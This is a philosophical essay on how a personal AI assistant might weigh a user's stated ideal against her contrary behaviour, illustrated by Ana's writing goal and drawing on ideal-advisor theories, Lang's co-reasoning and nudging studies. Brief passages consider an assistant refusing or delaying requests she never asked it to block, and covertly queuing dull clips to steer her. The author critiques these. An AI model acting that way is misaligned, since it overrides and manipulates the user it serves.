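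Ana-Plus would know how Ana feels at noon after writing and after watching, and whether the novel is likely to be any good. Ana-Plus isn't about to make the effort, so she needn't give it extra weight. She would presumably want Ana to write if the satisfaction outweighed the effort, and to give up the plan if it didn't. So Railton's account doesn't favour the stated ideal as such, because Ana-Plus could overrule a romantic ideal as easily as a craving.

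An assistant has more to infer on Railton's account than on Frankfurt's or Watson's. Railton expects that what A+ would want for A will usually go together with A's physical and psychological well-being. If Ana is regularly in better spirits after writing, that is evidence about what is good for her, even if she hasn't noticed the pattern.

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that this approach is unworkable. To compare the lives open to her, Ana-Plus would have to know what each is like from the inside. Gwern's summary of the argument, *Against utilitarianism*, distinguishes two ways she might find out. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But then she couldn't know what a first acceptance letter is like for someone who has never published anything, because she would remember getting several. Or she could forget each life before starting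 the next and recover all the memories at the end. But she might have ended her life as a novelist thinking lawyers dull and her life as a lawyer thinking novelists self-absorbed, and it isn't clear which verdict she should adopt once she remembers both.

Gwern replies that the argument works only if the advisor must never be wrong. People make rough comparisons between lives all the time, and a rough ranking might be good enough. One commenter adds that some pairs of lives may have no ranking, and that this need not count against a theory of well-being. I think these replies succeed for many everyday choices.

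Ana has tried both writing and watching, so she doesn't need to live two whole lives to compare them. The objection is more serious for her ideal of becoming a writer, because that might change what she cares about, and so how she would judge the life she gave up.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a separate doubt about whether Ana would have any reason to care what Ana-Plus wanted. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to know what this is like for the friends, but if she has none herself, an empathetic advisor's wishes may not matter to her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an informed self who has converted to a religion, a choice the facts permitted but didn't require. He would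 like his actual self to convert too, but the actual self could reasonably decline.

Shemmer also notes that wanting something for a person isn't the same as wanting what is good for them. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often for John's own benefit. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent doesn't help define a person's good, because benevolence already means caring about that person's good. Shemmer proposes instead that the advice must be justifiable, at least in principle, to someone the actual person could reasonably trust. Otherwise it is an imposition rather than advice. An assistant could apply this test to its own advice. Telling Ana "You've been more cheerful after writing" might pass, but "a wiser version of you would want this" gives her nothing to assess.

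Norlin doubts Rosati has shown that a fully informed advisor is impossible, and notes that her arguments apply only to *full* information. These arguments leave room for a more modest standard, such as what Ana would want if she were calm and had the facts available to her. Lonnie, for example, only needs to know that he is dehydrated.

Rosati also objects that these theories start from a person's current motives, while someone's ideal of who to be may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting personal ideals among the motives. On this view Ana-Plus would begin with Ana's wish to be a writer as well as her taste for videos. The ideal would influence the advice without deciding it. (Agnes Callard's work on aspiration concerns people who are still learning to appreciate the values they pursue, which makes their ideals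 harder to count in this way.)

AI researchers have considered a version of the ideal advisor called "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), in which an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. In the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, one commenter imagines a person reaching for a glass without knowing that it contains bleach. An AI that worked out what the person would choose if they knew what it knows would offer water. The commenter also warns against trusting whichever self has had the relevant experience, since a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea. Others note that an AI needs only a reasonable estimate of what is good for someone, so it may not matter if nobody can define the perfect advisor. That answers part of Sobel's objection, but an estimate can still fail to represent Ana.

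### The inner rational agent in economics

Economists usually judge policies by people's preferences, so they need a way to handle conflicting choices. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), try to provide one without asking what people really want. Their basic rule is that one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when both are available. Ana chooses writing in the evening but video in the morning, so the rule ranks neither above the other.

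Bernheim and Rangel then allow an observer to discard some choices if there is independent evidence of a mistake. American visitors to London sometimes step in front of traffic because they look the wrong way. Nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit, because we know they misunderstood their situation. Ana's assistant could likewise discard a morning request if she thought she was asking for five minutes of video and autoplay gave her an hour.

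Present bias is harder to classify as a mistake. At 7 a.m. Ana knows what writing involves and what the videos are like, but she gives the immediate effort more weight than she did the evening before. The assistant would need a reason to prefer the evening's weights before calling this a mistake, and the reversal alone doesn't provide one. Bernheim and Rangel's method therefore lets the assistant discount particular choices made in error, without giving the ideal self authority over the rest.

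Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that much of this field relies on a picture of people that psychology doesn't support. In this picture, a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and economists could find the agent's consistent preferences by correcting for the shell's errors.

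Infante and colleagues take one of their examples from a well-known discussion of a cafeteria, where customers tend to take whichever food is displayed most prominently. They imagine a customer with perfect attention, memory, reasoning and self-control. He might still want the cake more when it was at the front of the counter. That wouldn't be an error of logic, because logic doesn't determine how much anyone should want cake. So even perfect reasoning might not produce a preference that stayed the same wherever the cake was.

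If they are right, the assistant could remove the effects of tiredness and autoplay from Ana's log and still find no fixed preference between writing and video. It could accurately report that she prefers one in the evening and the other in the morning, but it couldn't claim to have found which she "really" prefers.

*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers this objection and four others. It concludes that economists are justified in relying on certain theories of this kind, although it accepts that these theories face significant conceptual and practical challenges. The dispute matters most when an assistant tries to calculate a preference that Ana has never expressed. Ana set her goal herself on that first evening, so the assistant can take it seriously without assuming that she has a perfectly rational agent inside her.

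### An earlier self and a later one

Ana set that goal two weeks ago and has only now made her request. Philosophers of medicine have examined a much more extreme conflict between an earlier decision and a later wish. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. She enjoyed her books, though she seemed to read pages at random, and she painted much the same picture again and again. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease she developed.

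Dworkin thinks they should follow the document, even though Margo now enjoys her life. He distinguishes experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life a good one. When Margo could still reflect on her life as a whole, she judged that living on with dementia would make it worse. Her right to make such decisions covers her later condition, and because she can no longer make a new one, the old one still stands.

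Rebecca Dresser disagrees in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argues that someone writing an advance directive may know little about the condition she is planning for, and can't take account of interests she will develop later. She also thinks many people care less than Dworkin supposes about giving their lives an overall shape. Severe dementia may also leave so little psychological connection between the writer and the later patient that it is unclear whether the writer is deciding for herself or for somebody else. Dresser would have doctors give weight to Margo as she is now.

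Dworkin's argument depends on Margo having lost the ability to change her decision. Ana may be sleepy at 7 a.m., but she can still reconsider what she wants from her mornings, and a new decision would replace the old one. His reasoning therefore gives the assistant no right to hold her to what she decided on the first evening, even though writing looks like a critical interest and videos like an experiential one. If she had also asked it to refuse her morning requests, that precommitment would be a stronger reason to hesitate, though she could still cancel it.

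Dresser's objection about knowledge applies to Ana, but the one about identity doesn't, because nobody becomes a different person in two weeks. Ana was calmer on the first evening, but she had never tried to write every day, and she now has two weeks' experience of trying. An assistant that always preferred the reflective self would ignore what she has learned.

Over ten years the conflict would look more like Margo's. An assistant that still promoted the ambitions Ana had at 25 could be serving someone she had little in common with. Waiting to see which life she ends up endorsing may not help either, because she might endorse a writer's life if she became a writer and a lawyer's if she became a lawyer. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* notes that it is difficult to let preferences break such ties, since one then has to decide which preference should do so.

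### Ideals a person states and ideals an observer computes

Ana stated her ideal herself. A system like the one Khambatta and colleagues built can also use a person's other answers to predict what she would ideally want. Suppose Ana's assistant predicts from her other answers that she would ideally learn Italian, which she has never mentioned. Both goals could appear in her user model under the heading "ideal self", but most of the arguments above support only the one she stated.

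Frankfurt's argument depends on Ana siding with one of her desires, and she hasn't sided with learning Italian. Nobody else can do this for her, however well they predict what she would choose. In Watson's account, the assistant might correctly predict what she would say in a cool moment, but until she says it, the assistant has a guess about her values, which it can check by asking. Dworkin's argument concerns decisions a person has made, and Ana has made none about Italian.

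For all three, it matters that the ideal is Ana's, and her telling the assistant about it is only evidence that it is. She could hold an ideal without stating it, or state one she doesn't hold to please her writing group. Still, she can withdraw a statement she made, whereas she may not know that the assistant has calculated anything.

Railton's account supports ideals that a person has never stated, since clear liquids were good for Lonnie before he had thought of them. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind desire-based theories is that the standards for judging someone's life mustn't be completely alien to her own ends. Learning Italian might meet that condition, but its authority would come from what Ana-Plus would actually want, and the assistant has only an estimate of that. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, any such estimate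 depends on assumptions about which parts of Ana's behaviour are mistakes. Railton also warns that giving someone so much information might alter the psychology we are trying to measure.

Isaiah Berlin raised a further, political worry about people who claim to speak for another person's higher self and then coerce her in its name. A stated ideal offers some protection, because Ana can say that the assistant has misunderstood it. If the assistant instead computed an ideal for her and treated her objections as more evidence of her irrationality, she would have no way to correct it.

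In many cases the assistant doesn't need to act on its calculation. Someone could tell Lonnie that he is dehydrated. If he then wants water, the preference is his own, and nobody has to appeal to Lonnie-Plus. If he understands and still wants the milk, his friends can argue that water would be better for him, but they can no longer claim to be only carrying out his wishes.

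## Telling a lapse from a change of mind

The arguments for giving weight to Ana's ideal no longer apply once she has given it up. Suppose the assistant mentions her manuscript at 7 a.m. and she answers that she doesn't care about writing any more. If that is true, the assistant should stop planning her mornings around writing, but if she is only excusing this one morning, she may wish by the evening that the assistant hadn't believed her.

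### The Anchoring Problem

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang argues that neither of two fixed rules solves the Anchoring Problem. An assistant could "drop anchor" and hold Ana to the values she started with, but people's values do change, and we accept this when they rewrite a will, get divorced or withdraw consent. If it instead "chased the horizon" and adopted whatever ideal she professes now, Ana could edit her ideal to match each morning's behaviour, and there would have been little point in telling the assistant about it.

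*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the population is worse off the more strongly an AI anchors to people's past preferences. The paper suggests that an AI that learned quickly might avoid some of this harm, but Ana's assistant would still have to know which of her statements to learn from.

Lang returns to the guest whose host offers a meat dish. The advisor believes the guest has lapsed from vegetarianism and wants to go back to it, so it advises against the meat. The guest replies that this isn't who they are or want to be. They are denying that they have the ideal, not asking the advisor to put tonight's dinner ahead of it.

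Lang sees three possible explanations. The model may have been wrong from the start, perhaps because the advisor read too much into a remark about a cookbook. The user may have changed. Or the model may still be right and the user is denying it, to excuse a lapse or out of poor self-knowledge. An honest user with good self-knowledge can easily tell the first two apart, since "I never wanted that" suggests the model was always wrong and "I no longer want that" suggests a change. But someone excusing a lapse will say one of the same two things.

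Lang's list has no separate category for a goal the person still holds but can't pursue at the moment, for lack of time, money or health. Suppose Ana's employer moves a daily meeting to 7:30. Her record is right, her values are the same and she isn't being weak. But if she is tired of reminders, she may say "I'm not doing that now", which sounds like a change of mind. An assistant that took this literally would delete a goal she'd want back when the early meetings stop. If it assumed a lapse instead, it would urge her to try harder at something she can't do.

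Her calendar should help, because it shows which mornings have no meeting. If she writes on those mornings, the meeting probably explains why she doesn't write on the others. If she watches videos on those mornings too, the meeting is at most part of the explanation. An obstacle that lasts long enough can also lead to a real change of mind, if she stops wanting to do what it prevents.

### Callard on conflict and aspiration

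Lang takes his account of lapses from the philosopher Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018), which distinguishes two ways a person's desires can conflict. In an extrinsic conflict, the desires call for incompatible actions. Lang imagines a visitor with one day in a town that has wonderful hiking trails and a first-rate orchestra. She can't do both, but loving the hills is no reason not to love Beethoven, and a second day would solve her problem. In an intrinsic conflict, the desires oppose each other directly, and each belongs to a way of seeing the situation that leaves out the other's reasons. Lang compares this to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit but never both at once.

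The aspiring vegetarian has an intrinsic conflict, meaning that her two points of view disagree about what counts as a reason. The taste of meat is no reason to eat it from her dominant point of view, which she endorses when she thinks about it, but it matters a good deal from her subordinate one. She therefore can't settle the conflict by weighing her reasons. When she lapses, she acts on a reason from the subordinate point of view while still believing that the dominant one is right, so she can sincerely say that she knows better.

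An aspirant, in Callard's sense, is trying to acquire a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic" because she acts on them before they are completely hers. She can appreciate part of such a reason now, but the rest will be clear only to the person she is trying to become. Ana might write partly to have pages to show her writing group, and partly for whatever novelists find in a morning's work, which she can't yet describe. So explaining her goal badly doesn't mean she has stopped caring about it. She may also fail to see how a piece of advice would help her, and reject the goal along with the advice.

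Some changes of mind have causes the earlier self couldn't have anticipated. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is the standard work on these. Ji (2026) summarises its main distinction in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. An experience is epistemically transformative if people can't know what they need to about it until they have it. It is personally transformative if it may change their preferences, values or identity. Having a first child may be both.

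If Ana had a baby, her ideal could change suddenly, and the record of her earlier mornings wouldn't explain why. Lang accepts that a transformative experience can justify a radical change of course. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that assistants have little access to such experiences, so an assistant may learn that Ana's ideal has changed without learning why.

A person can also change without deciding to. Ji borrows from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit a contrast between opting for a future, where a person faces the choice as her own, and drifting into it through inertia or circumstance. Ana could miss one morning after another until she no longer wanted to write. A year later, neither she nor anyone else could say when her lapses had become a change of mind. She might be happy with the result, since Ji points out that people can be satisfied with a life they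 drifted into, or find the one they chose painful.

### Signs of a lapse

Drawing on Callard's account, Lang suggests that an advisor should look at whether the user's conflict is intrinsic or extrinsic. If lapses happen only in intrinsic conflicts, the advisor can rule out a lapse when the conflict is extrinsic and help the user weigh her options.

Using this test would be a mistake with Ana. Her ideal allows up to 30 minutes of video a day, so writing and watching are compatible and mostly compete for time, which makes her conflict largely extrinsic. But present bias alone can make her reverse her plans. The assistant would look for a scheduling problem and miss the lapse.

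Feelings can also help distinguish the two. Someone who feels that they have betrayed themselves has probably lapsed, while someone who feels estranged from the old goal has probably revised it. Lang treats these feelings as evidence that other facts can outweigh, and mentions Huck Finn, who felt guilty for acting well. People can also feel guilty about a goal they have given up or never really had. Years after deciding against law school, Ana might still feel guilty whenever her mother mentioned it.

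Lang is also suspicious when people reason from "I find this intolerably hard" to "this asks too much". People often feel that their values demand too much just when they have to act on them. He discusses a case from the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, in which a user asks for utilitarian advice, finds it too demanding and decides not to be a utilitarian after all. That might be an excuse, but the user might also have discovered what they believed all along, which Lang counts as a legitimate change.

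This suspicion makes more sense for moral values than for Ana's goal. If we have a moral duty to help a stranger, we may still have it however tired we are. Ana has no duty to write fiction, and discovering that she hates writing it is about as good a reason to stop as she could have.

When the signs are unclear, Lang would have the advisor support the dominant point of view by default, because the user has endorsed it on reflection. The user can still challenge it, since what looks like temptation may be the beginning of a new aspiration. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow some shifts in people's moral preferences over time and perhaps ignore others, depending on what caused them. A later judgement deserves more weight if the person has thought harder about the information, and less if they have stopped paying attention to it. Both may be true of Ana, who is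 half asleep but has two weeks' experience of trying to write.

### Co-reasoning

No list of signs will settle every case, so Lang proposes that the user and the advisor work it out together through a continuing exchange of reasons, which he calls co-reasoning. The advisor contributes the patterns it finds in a long record, and the user contributes what she notices about herself and everything that happens where the advisor can't see it. Each can ask the other to explain. If the advisor doubts what Ana says, it has to tell her why, and its explanation has to match how it actually reached the doubt. Lang acknowledges that this is difficult with language models, because the reasons they give can differ sharply from the process that produced the answer.

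The conversation starts from the presumption that a person who held a value yesterday still holds it today unless something has changed. A claimed change needs more support if it is large, sudden or poorly explained. If Ana said she wanted to move her writing to the evenings because of the new meeting, the advisor would update its model of her. If she announced at 7 a.m. that she had never cared about books, it wouldn't overrule her, but it would ask for some reason before revising the model. When the evidence is inconclusive, it should leave the model unchanged and wait.

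Lang suggests questions for the wavering utilitarian that the assistant could adapt for Ana. It might ask whether she once wanted to write every morning, and what she was feeling when it mentioned the manuscript. It might also ask whether anything else had seemed too demanding at first, and what makes this different. She might realise that she enjoys writing but hates doing it first thing in the morning, and settle on Saturday afternoons. Lang's utilitarian could similarly end up believing only that we must prevent serious harm when we can do so with little sacrifice. In both cases the conversation produces a more accurate goal, which the assistant wouldn't have found by deciding between "lapse" and "change of mind".

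Conversation may also be good for the user. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* argues that recommender systems based on people's online behaviour bypass and erode the skills people need to form preferences by deliberation. It recommends systems that talk with the user instead. If the paper is right, asking Ana might be worthwhile even when her answer leaves the assistant as unsure as before.

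### A worked diagnosis

The assistant can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to shift its opinion when Ana says that she no longer cares, but it needs some starting assumptions. Suppose it has checked her calendar and found no obstacle, and it starts with a probability of 0.6 for a lapse, 0.3 for a change of mind and 0.1 for a wrong record. The numbers here are invented.

It then notices that she still sets her writing alarm every night. It thinks that she would do this with probability 0.7 if she were lapsing, 0.1 if she had changed her mind and 0.2 if the record had been wrong all along. Multiplying each pair gives 0.42, 0.03 and 0.02. These add up to 0.47, and dividing by that total gives about 0.89, 0.06 and 0.04. (An alarm that repeats automatically would show much less, because she might simply have forgotten to turn it off.)

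Now she says that she doesn't care about writing any more. The assistant puts the probability of her saying this at 0.9 if she has changed her mind or if the record was wrong, but at only 0.2 if she is lapsing, because she would then say it only as an excuse.

| What the assistant knows | Lapse | Change of mind | Wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| She still sets the alarm | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
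| She also says she no longer cares | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| The same evidence, if excuses have probability 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

After Ana's plain denial, the assistant still thinks a lapse is about three times as likely as a change of mind. That estimate puts the probability of an excuse at 0.2. At about 0.064, the two explanations would be equally likely, and at 0.05, a change of mind would be more likely. Whether the assistant believes Ana therefore depends on how often it assumes people deceive themselves or the assistant when they disown a goal.

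Nobody has a good figure for that. Measuring it would require a set of cases in which people had disowned a goal and it was known whether they had changed their minds. The assistant could look at Ana's history. If she had given up running three times and gone back to it each time, it might reasonably suspect an excuse, though each return might also have been another change of mind.

Asking again in the evening would probably help more than arguing in the morning, because she has less reason to make excuses when no videos are waiting. Suppose the probability of an excuse is only 0.05 then, and she repeats that she no longer cares. The probability of a lapse falls from 0.65 to about 0.09, while a change of mind rises from 0.21 to 0.54 and a wrong record from 0.14 to 0.36. This somewhat overstates the effect, since she may be repeating herself just to be consistent. Her answers also can't distinguish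 a change of mind from a wrong record, because she is equally likely to give them in either case. The assistant would have to ask whether she ever wanted to write every morning.

### Justifying a change of mind to software

People can leave a choir without convincing anyone that they have stopped enjoying it, so Ana may wonder why she should have to convince her assistant that her values have changed. Lang answers that she doesn't have to defend her new values, only give the assistant some reason to believe that they have changed, because it doesn't see her life and depends on what she tells it. He admits that explaining why one has dropped an old ideal often turns into defending the new one.

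This is a good reason for the assistant to ask, but a weaker reason to refuse to update its model. If writing every morning stays on record as Ana's goal, Lang's advisor will presumably keep steering her towards it, so the refusal affects her even though the advisor has no veto. The advisor could instead record that she has withdrawn the goal and, separately, that it isn't sure the withdrawal will last.

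People also tend to have to justify giving up a goal but not adopting one. On that first evening, Ana announced a demanding new ideal without explaining it, and the assistant wrote it down. By Lang's own standard, it should have asked for her reasons then as well. If it asks only when she drops a goal, its records will fill up with ambitions that were easier to add than to remove.

The burden will be heavier for some people than for others. Co-reasoning relies on open questions, which didn't suit everyone in the health-goal experiment by Chen and colleagues, and Callard's aspirants can't fully state their reasons. Lang leaves to future work the case of users who have little self-insight or little capacity for long discussions.

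The advisor also can't be neutral about what a lapse is. An advisor built on Socrates' view, that nobody knowingly acts against their better judgement, would treat every apparent lapse as ignorance or compulsion. Users couldn't safely choose the theory for themselves, because an advisor that approved a change to its own rules for judging changes would give up the authority it had relied on to approve it. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, suggests telling users which theory the product relies on, and says his own could be advertised as "Callardian".

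### Cases that sound alike

Even a patient conversation may not separate an excuse from a real change of mind. Lang concedes that in the trickiest cases it seems almost hopeless to tell them apart from what the user says. More talk helps only if someone making an excuse would answer differently from someone who has changed their mind, and an articulate person can find a good reason in either case. Once Ana knows which explanations her assistant accepts, she can supply them, much as the listeners in the music experiment changed how they used the like button.

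Her behaviour when nothing tempts her may be better evidence. If she turns off the alarm on a Sunday evening, or tells her writing group that she is leaving, she has acted on her change of mind at a time when doing so doesn't get her any videos. Lang asks only that an advisor's judgements be reliable, not perfect, which is fair, but nobody has measured whether co-reasoning meets that standard.

The advisor can also draw on far more evidence than the user. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary on Lang's paper, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz imagines an advisor telling its user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present denial is an outlier. The user may find this hard to resist, even if the advisor is wrong. Lang replies that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist. If 30 close friends and relatives told Ana the same thing, or she found the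 same pattern in her own diary, she should take it seriously.

Lang is right about one of the questions in dispute. If Ana claims that she never wanted to write, 132 statements to the contrary should make her doubt her memory. They are much weaker evidence about whether she has stopped wanting to. A real change of mind has to start on some day, and on that day it will be an outlier. The 132 earlier statements would be the same whether she changed her mind this morning or was only making an excuse.

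### Predicting what Ana has to decide

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, raises a deeper objection, which would apply even if the assistant's estimates were excellent. He develops an argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams about the question "What should I do?". In one sense, the question is about which action the relevant considerations favour, and somebody else could answer it. But a person who knows that answer still has to decide whether to act on it or do what she would rather do, and only she can make that decision.

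An AI trained on Ana's values might predict very well which considerations she would find relevant, but Queloz argues that it still couldn't determine how important each one is to her in this situation. He thinks this matters most in what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, where each option is better in some respects and neither is better overall, even when all the facts are known. His example is someone choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting. Deciding may feel to them like discovering something about themselves, but nobody else can make that discovery for them.

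In a later article, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz (2025) extends his criticism to both personalised and general advisors. Lang quotes his complaint that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide".

The worked diagnosis is open to this complaint because it treats Ana's "I don't care about writing any more" as evidence of something already true of her. But she may be making up her mind as she says it. If so, there was no earlier change of mind for the assistant to detect, and it would be strange to respond to her decision by telling her that she was 65% likely to be lapsing.

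Lang answers that the objection works only against advisors that dictate to their users. Co-reasoning leaves the decision with Ana, and he agrees with Queloz that AI may help people bear the burden of deciding but shouldn't relieve them of it. On Callard's account, the person has to decide, because deliberation can't resolve an intrinsic conflict. Lang's reply is convincing as long as the assistant only asks questions and offers evidence. It is less convincing when the assistant also judges whether Ana's revision is valid, because her decision then depends partly on its prediction.

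An assistant that helps someone decide risks making the decision for them. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* considers a person choosing between medicine and philosophy who reads an AI-written text, finds in it a reason to become someone who pursues truth whatever its practical use, and adopts that reason. The paper presents this as a way AI can help with a hard choice, but also considers the objection that the AI would then be the real author of the decision. If Ana's assistant suggested that she had outgrown fiction and she agreed, it might be impossible to tell whether the assistant had recognised a change of mind or caused one.

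Queloz's argument still leaves a use for prediction, because a decision may not last. Suppose that on nine mornings Ana sincerely decided to give up writing, and each evening she took it up again. On the tenth morning the decision is still hers, but the assistant can fairly tell her how the other nine turned out.

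## What an assistant can do when ideal and behaviour conflict

Ana's assistant usually has to respond before it knows whether she has lapsed or changed her mind. When she asks for more videos at 7 a.m., she probably doesn't want to discuss her values first. The assistant could obey or refuse, but it also has several options in between, such as making the videos slightly harder to get or reminding her about the writing.

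### Seven responses

This table starts with the response that constrains Ana least and ends with the one that constrains her most.

| Response | What happens at 7 a.m. |
|---|---|
| Comply in silence | The assistant queues the videos and doesn't mention writing. |
| Comply and mention the goal | It queues the videos and adds that she had planned to write this morning. |
| Ask | Before queuing anything, it asks whether she still wants to write today. |
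| Nudge | It queues the videos, and ten minutes later asks if she would like to go back to her manuscript. |
| Add delay | It tells her that the videos will start in five minutes. |
| Enforce a limit she set earlier | It stops the videos after 30 minutes, because she asked it to last night. |
| Refuse | It won't queue the videos, although she never asked it to hold them back. |

The order is only rough, because a mild response can become a burden if the assistant repeats it. A nudge every 30 seconds would bother Ana more than a single five-minute wait. The last two responses also feel similar in the moment because she can't watch either way, but they differ in whether she or the assistant made that decision.

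Complying in silence isn't completely neutral, because the assistant still decides how many clips to queue, in what order, and whether to pause after the tenth. It could pick dull clips so that Ana gives up sooner. This would look like ordinary compliance to her, so she couldn't object. I think that makes it worse than an open refusal, which she can at least argue with.

### Stakes, reversibility, confidence and consent

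Whether a reminder is worth giving depends on the stakes, as a rough calculation shows. In the worked diagnosis, the probability of a lapse was 0.65. Ana judges in the evening that a morning's writing brings her 8 units of satisfaction for 6 units of effort, a gain of 2. If a reminder gets her to write one time in five when she is lapsing, its expected benefit is 0.65 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.26 units. The reminder is worth giving only if it irritates her by less than that, which is about an eighth of what she gains from a morning's writing.

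Even if the assistant were certain that Ana was lapsing, the benefit would rise only to 0.4. So the assistant could spend weeks refining its diagnosis and still conclude that it should only mention the goal. A five-minute delay might work half the time and bring 0.65 units, but Ana would have to sit through it every morning, even when she had a good reason to rest.

Now suppose she asks the assistant at 7 a.m. to email the organisers of a writing residency and give up her place. If the place is worth 200 units to her and a question would change her mind one time in five when she is lapsing, the expected benefit of asking is 26 units. The assistant should ask, even if she finds the question very irritating.

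These sums use Ana's evening weights. By her 7 a.m. weights, writing is worth −1.2, so no reminder is worth giving. The calculation is therefore useful only to an assistant that already gives her ideal some authority.

The residency also differs from the videos because Ana can stop a video at any time but may never get the residency place back. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells an assistant to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and, if the user's goals are unclear, to minimise the irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. Ana's assistant could write the email and offer to hold it until the evening, unless the organisers need an answer by noon.

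The assistant's confidence affects which response to choose as well as how strong it should be. A nudge towards the manuscript assumes that Ana still wants to write, while a neutral question lets the assistant learn from her answer without assuming this. When the assistant is unsure, asking is usually better than nudging, even though nudging comes first in the table.

If Ana has already asked for reminders, each one will probably irritate her less, and the assistant is carrying out her request rather than acting on its own theory about her. I can't see what would justify blocking a few cooking clips without her consent. Refusal makes more sense for requests like those for the starvation diets discussed earlier, where the likely harm is serious and the person's own ideal is part of the problem.

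### Asking without arguing

A question at 7 a.m. can easily sound like an accusation. Counsellors who use motivational interviewing, a method developed by the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, try to avoid this. The method suits people who are in two minds about changing, such as heavy drinkers who half want to stop. These people tend to defend their current behaviour if a counsellor argues for change. The counsellor therefore asks open questions, reflects back the answers, and lets the person describe the gap between their values and their conduct.

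In one standard technique, the counsellor asks Ana how important writing is to her, from 0 to 10. If she says six, the counsellor asks why she didn't say three. To answer, Ana has to give her own reasons for writing. If the counsellor asked why she didn't say nine, she would give reasons against it.

Chatbots can hold conversations like this. Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers Towards the Decision to Quit*, tested one on 106 smokers. A week after the conversation, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. An automated check found that 98% of what the chatbot said met the standards of motivational interviewing, a higher share than for human counsellors, though smokers rated its empathy lower than people typically rate a human counsellor's. The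 study compared smokers' confidence with their own earlier ratings, so some of the increase might have happened without the chatbot, and smokers who feel more confident may still not quit.

*Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He et al., 2024) compared this style with its opposite by having 229 smokers talk to a chatbot that used either motivational interviewing or confrontation. People rated the motivational interviewing chatbot higher overall, mostly because they preferred the conversation, but intentions to quit rose in both groups. The gentler style may therefore help mainly by being easier to tolerate. That would matter more for Ana's assistant than for a chatbot she used once, since she can switch the assistant off.

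However, the counsellor wants the smoker to quit, and asking "why not three?" brings out only reasons to quit. If Ana has really lost interest in fiction, the same question would lead her to argue for a goal she is trying to drop. When a counsellor shouldn't favour either side, Miller and Rollnick recommend exploring the reasons for both equally. An assistant could do this until Ana confirms that she still wants to write, and only then ask questions that favour writing.

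The assistant also shouldn't ask too often. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions can train them to approve everything automatically. If Ana's assistant asked about her goal every morning, she would soon tap "yes, play the videos" without reading the question. It would probably learn more by asking once a week, when she isn't waiting for a video.

### Nudging people back to a declared intention

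Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, tested Intent Assistant, a program that nudges people while they use their computers. The user starts a session by typing an intention, such as "study", and the program asks up to two questions to make it more specific. It then checks the screen every two seconds, and a language model scores how far the screen's content strays from the intention, from 0 to 1. If the score reaches 0.5 and the user stays distracted for four seconds, the program sends a polite message asking whether they would like to go back to what they were doing. It repeats the message every 30 seconds until they return, and then praises them.

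The researchers chose polite messages after interviewing 11 frequent computer users, most of whom had tried blocking or time-tracking apps. One needed YouTube to study English, so they turned off a blocker and then got distracted. A program that takes the user's intention into account can allow the English lesson and still react to something else on the same site.

The participants in the main study were 22 students and job seekers in their teens, twenties and thirties who had all reported at least moderate trouble with digital distraction. They used three programs for a week each, in random order. One was Intent Assistant. Another prompted users for an intention at the start of each session and repeated it every 25 minutes, whatever they were doing. The third only recorded activity.

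| Measure | Recording only | Simple reminder | Intent Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time off task | not measured | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| Activity matched intention (1–5) | not measured | 4.23 | 4.44 |
| Absorbed in what they were doing (1–5) | 2.90 | 3.34 | 3.74 |
| Freedom from disruption (1–5) | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.09 |

An average session lasted 46 minutes, so the difference in time off task was just under three minutes. The same kind of language-model score that triggered the nudges also measured whether they worked. If the model wrongly treated a useful activity as a distraction, people might have learned to avoid it, and the program would have appeared to help. People's own ratings also favoured Intent Assistant, but they were only weakly related to the model's scores.

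Surprisingly, the simple reminder accounted for about half of the improvement in absorption, and people found it no more disruptive than having no reminders. Intent Assistant added the rest, but with noticeable interruptions, which about 41% of participants complained about. Several people also disliked answering its questions at the start of every session. For a goal as modest as Ana's, I would start with something like the simple reminder and add monitoring only if she asked for it.

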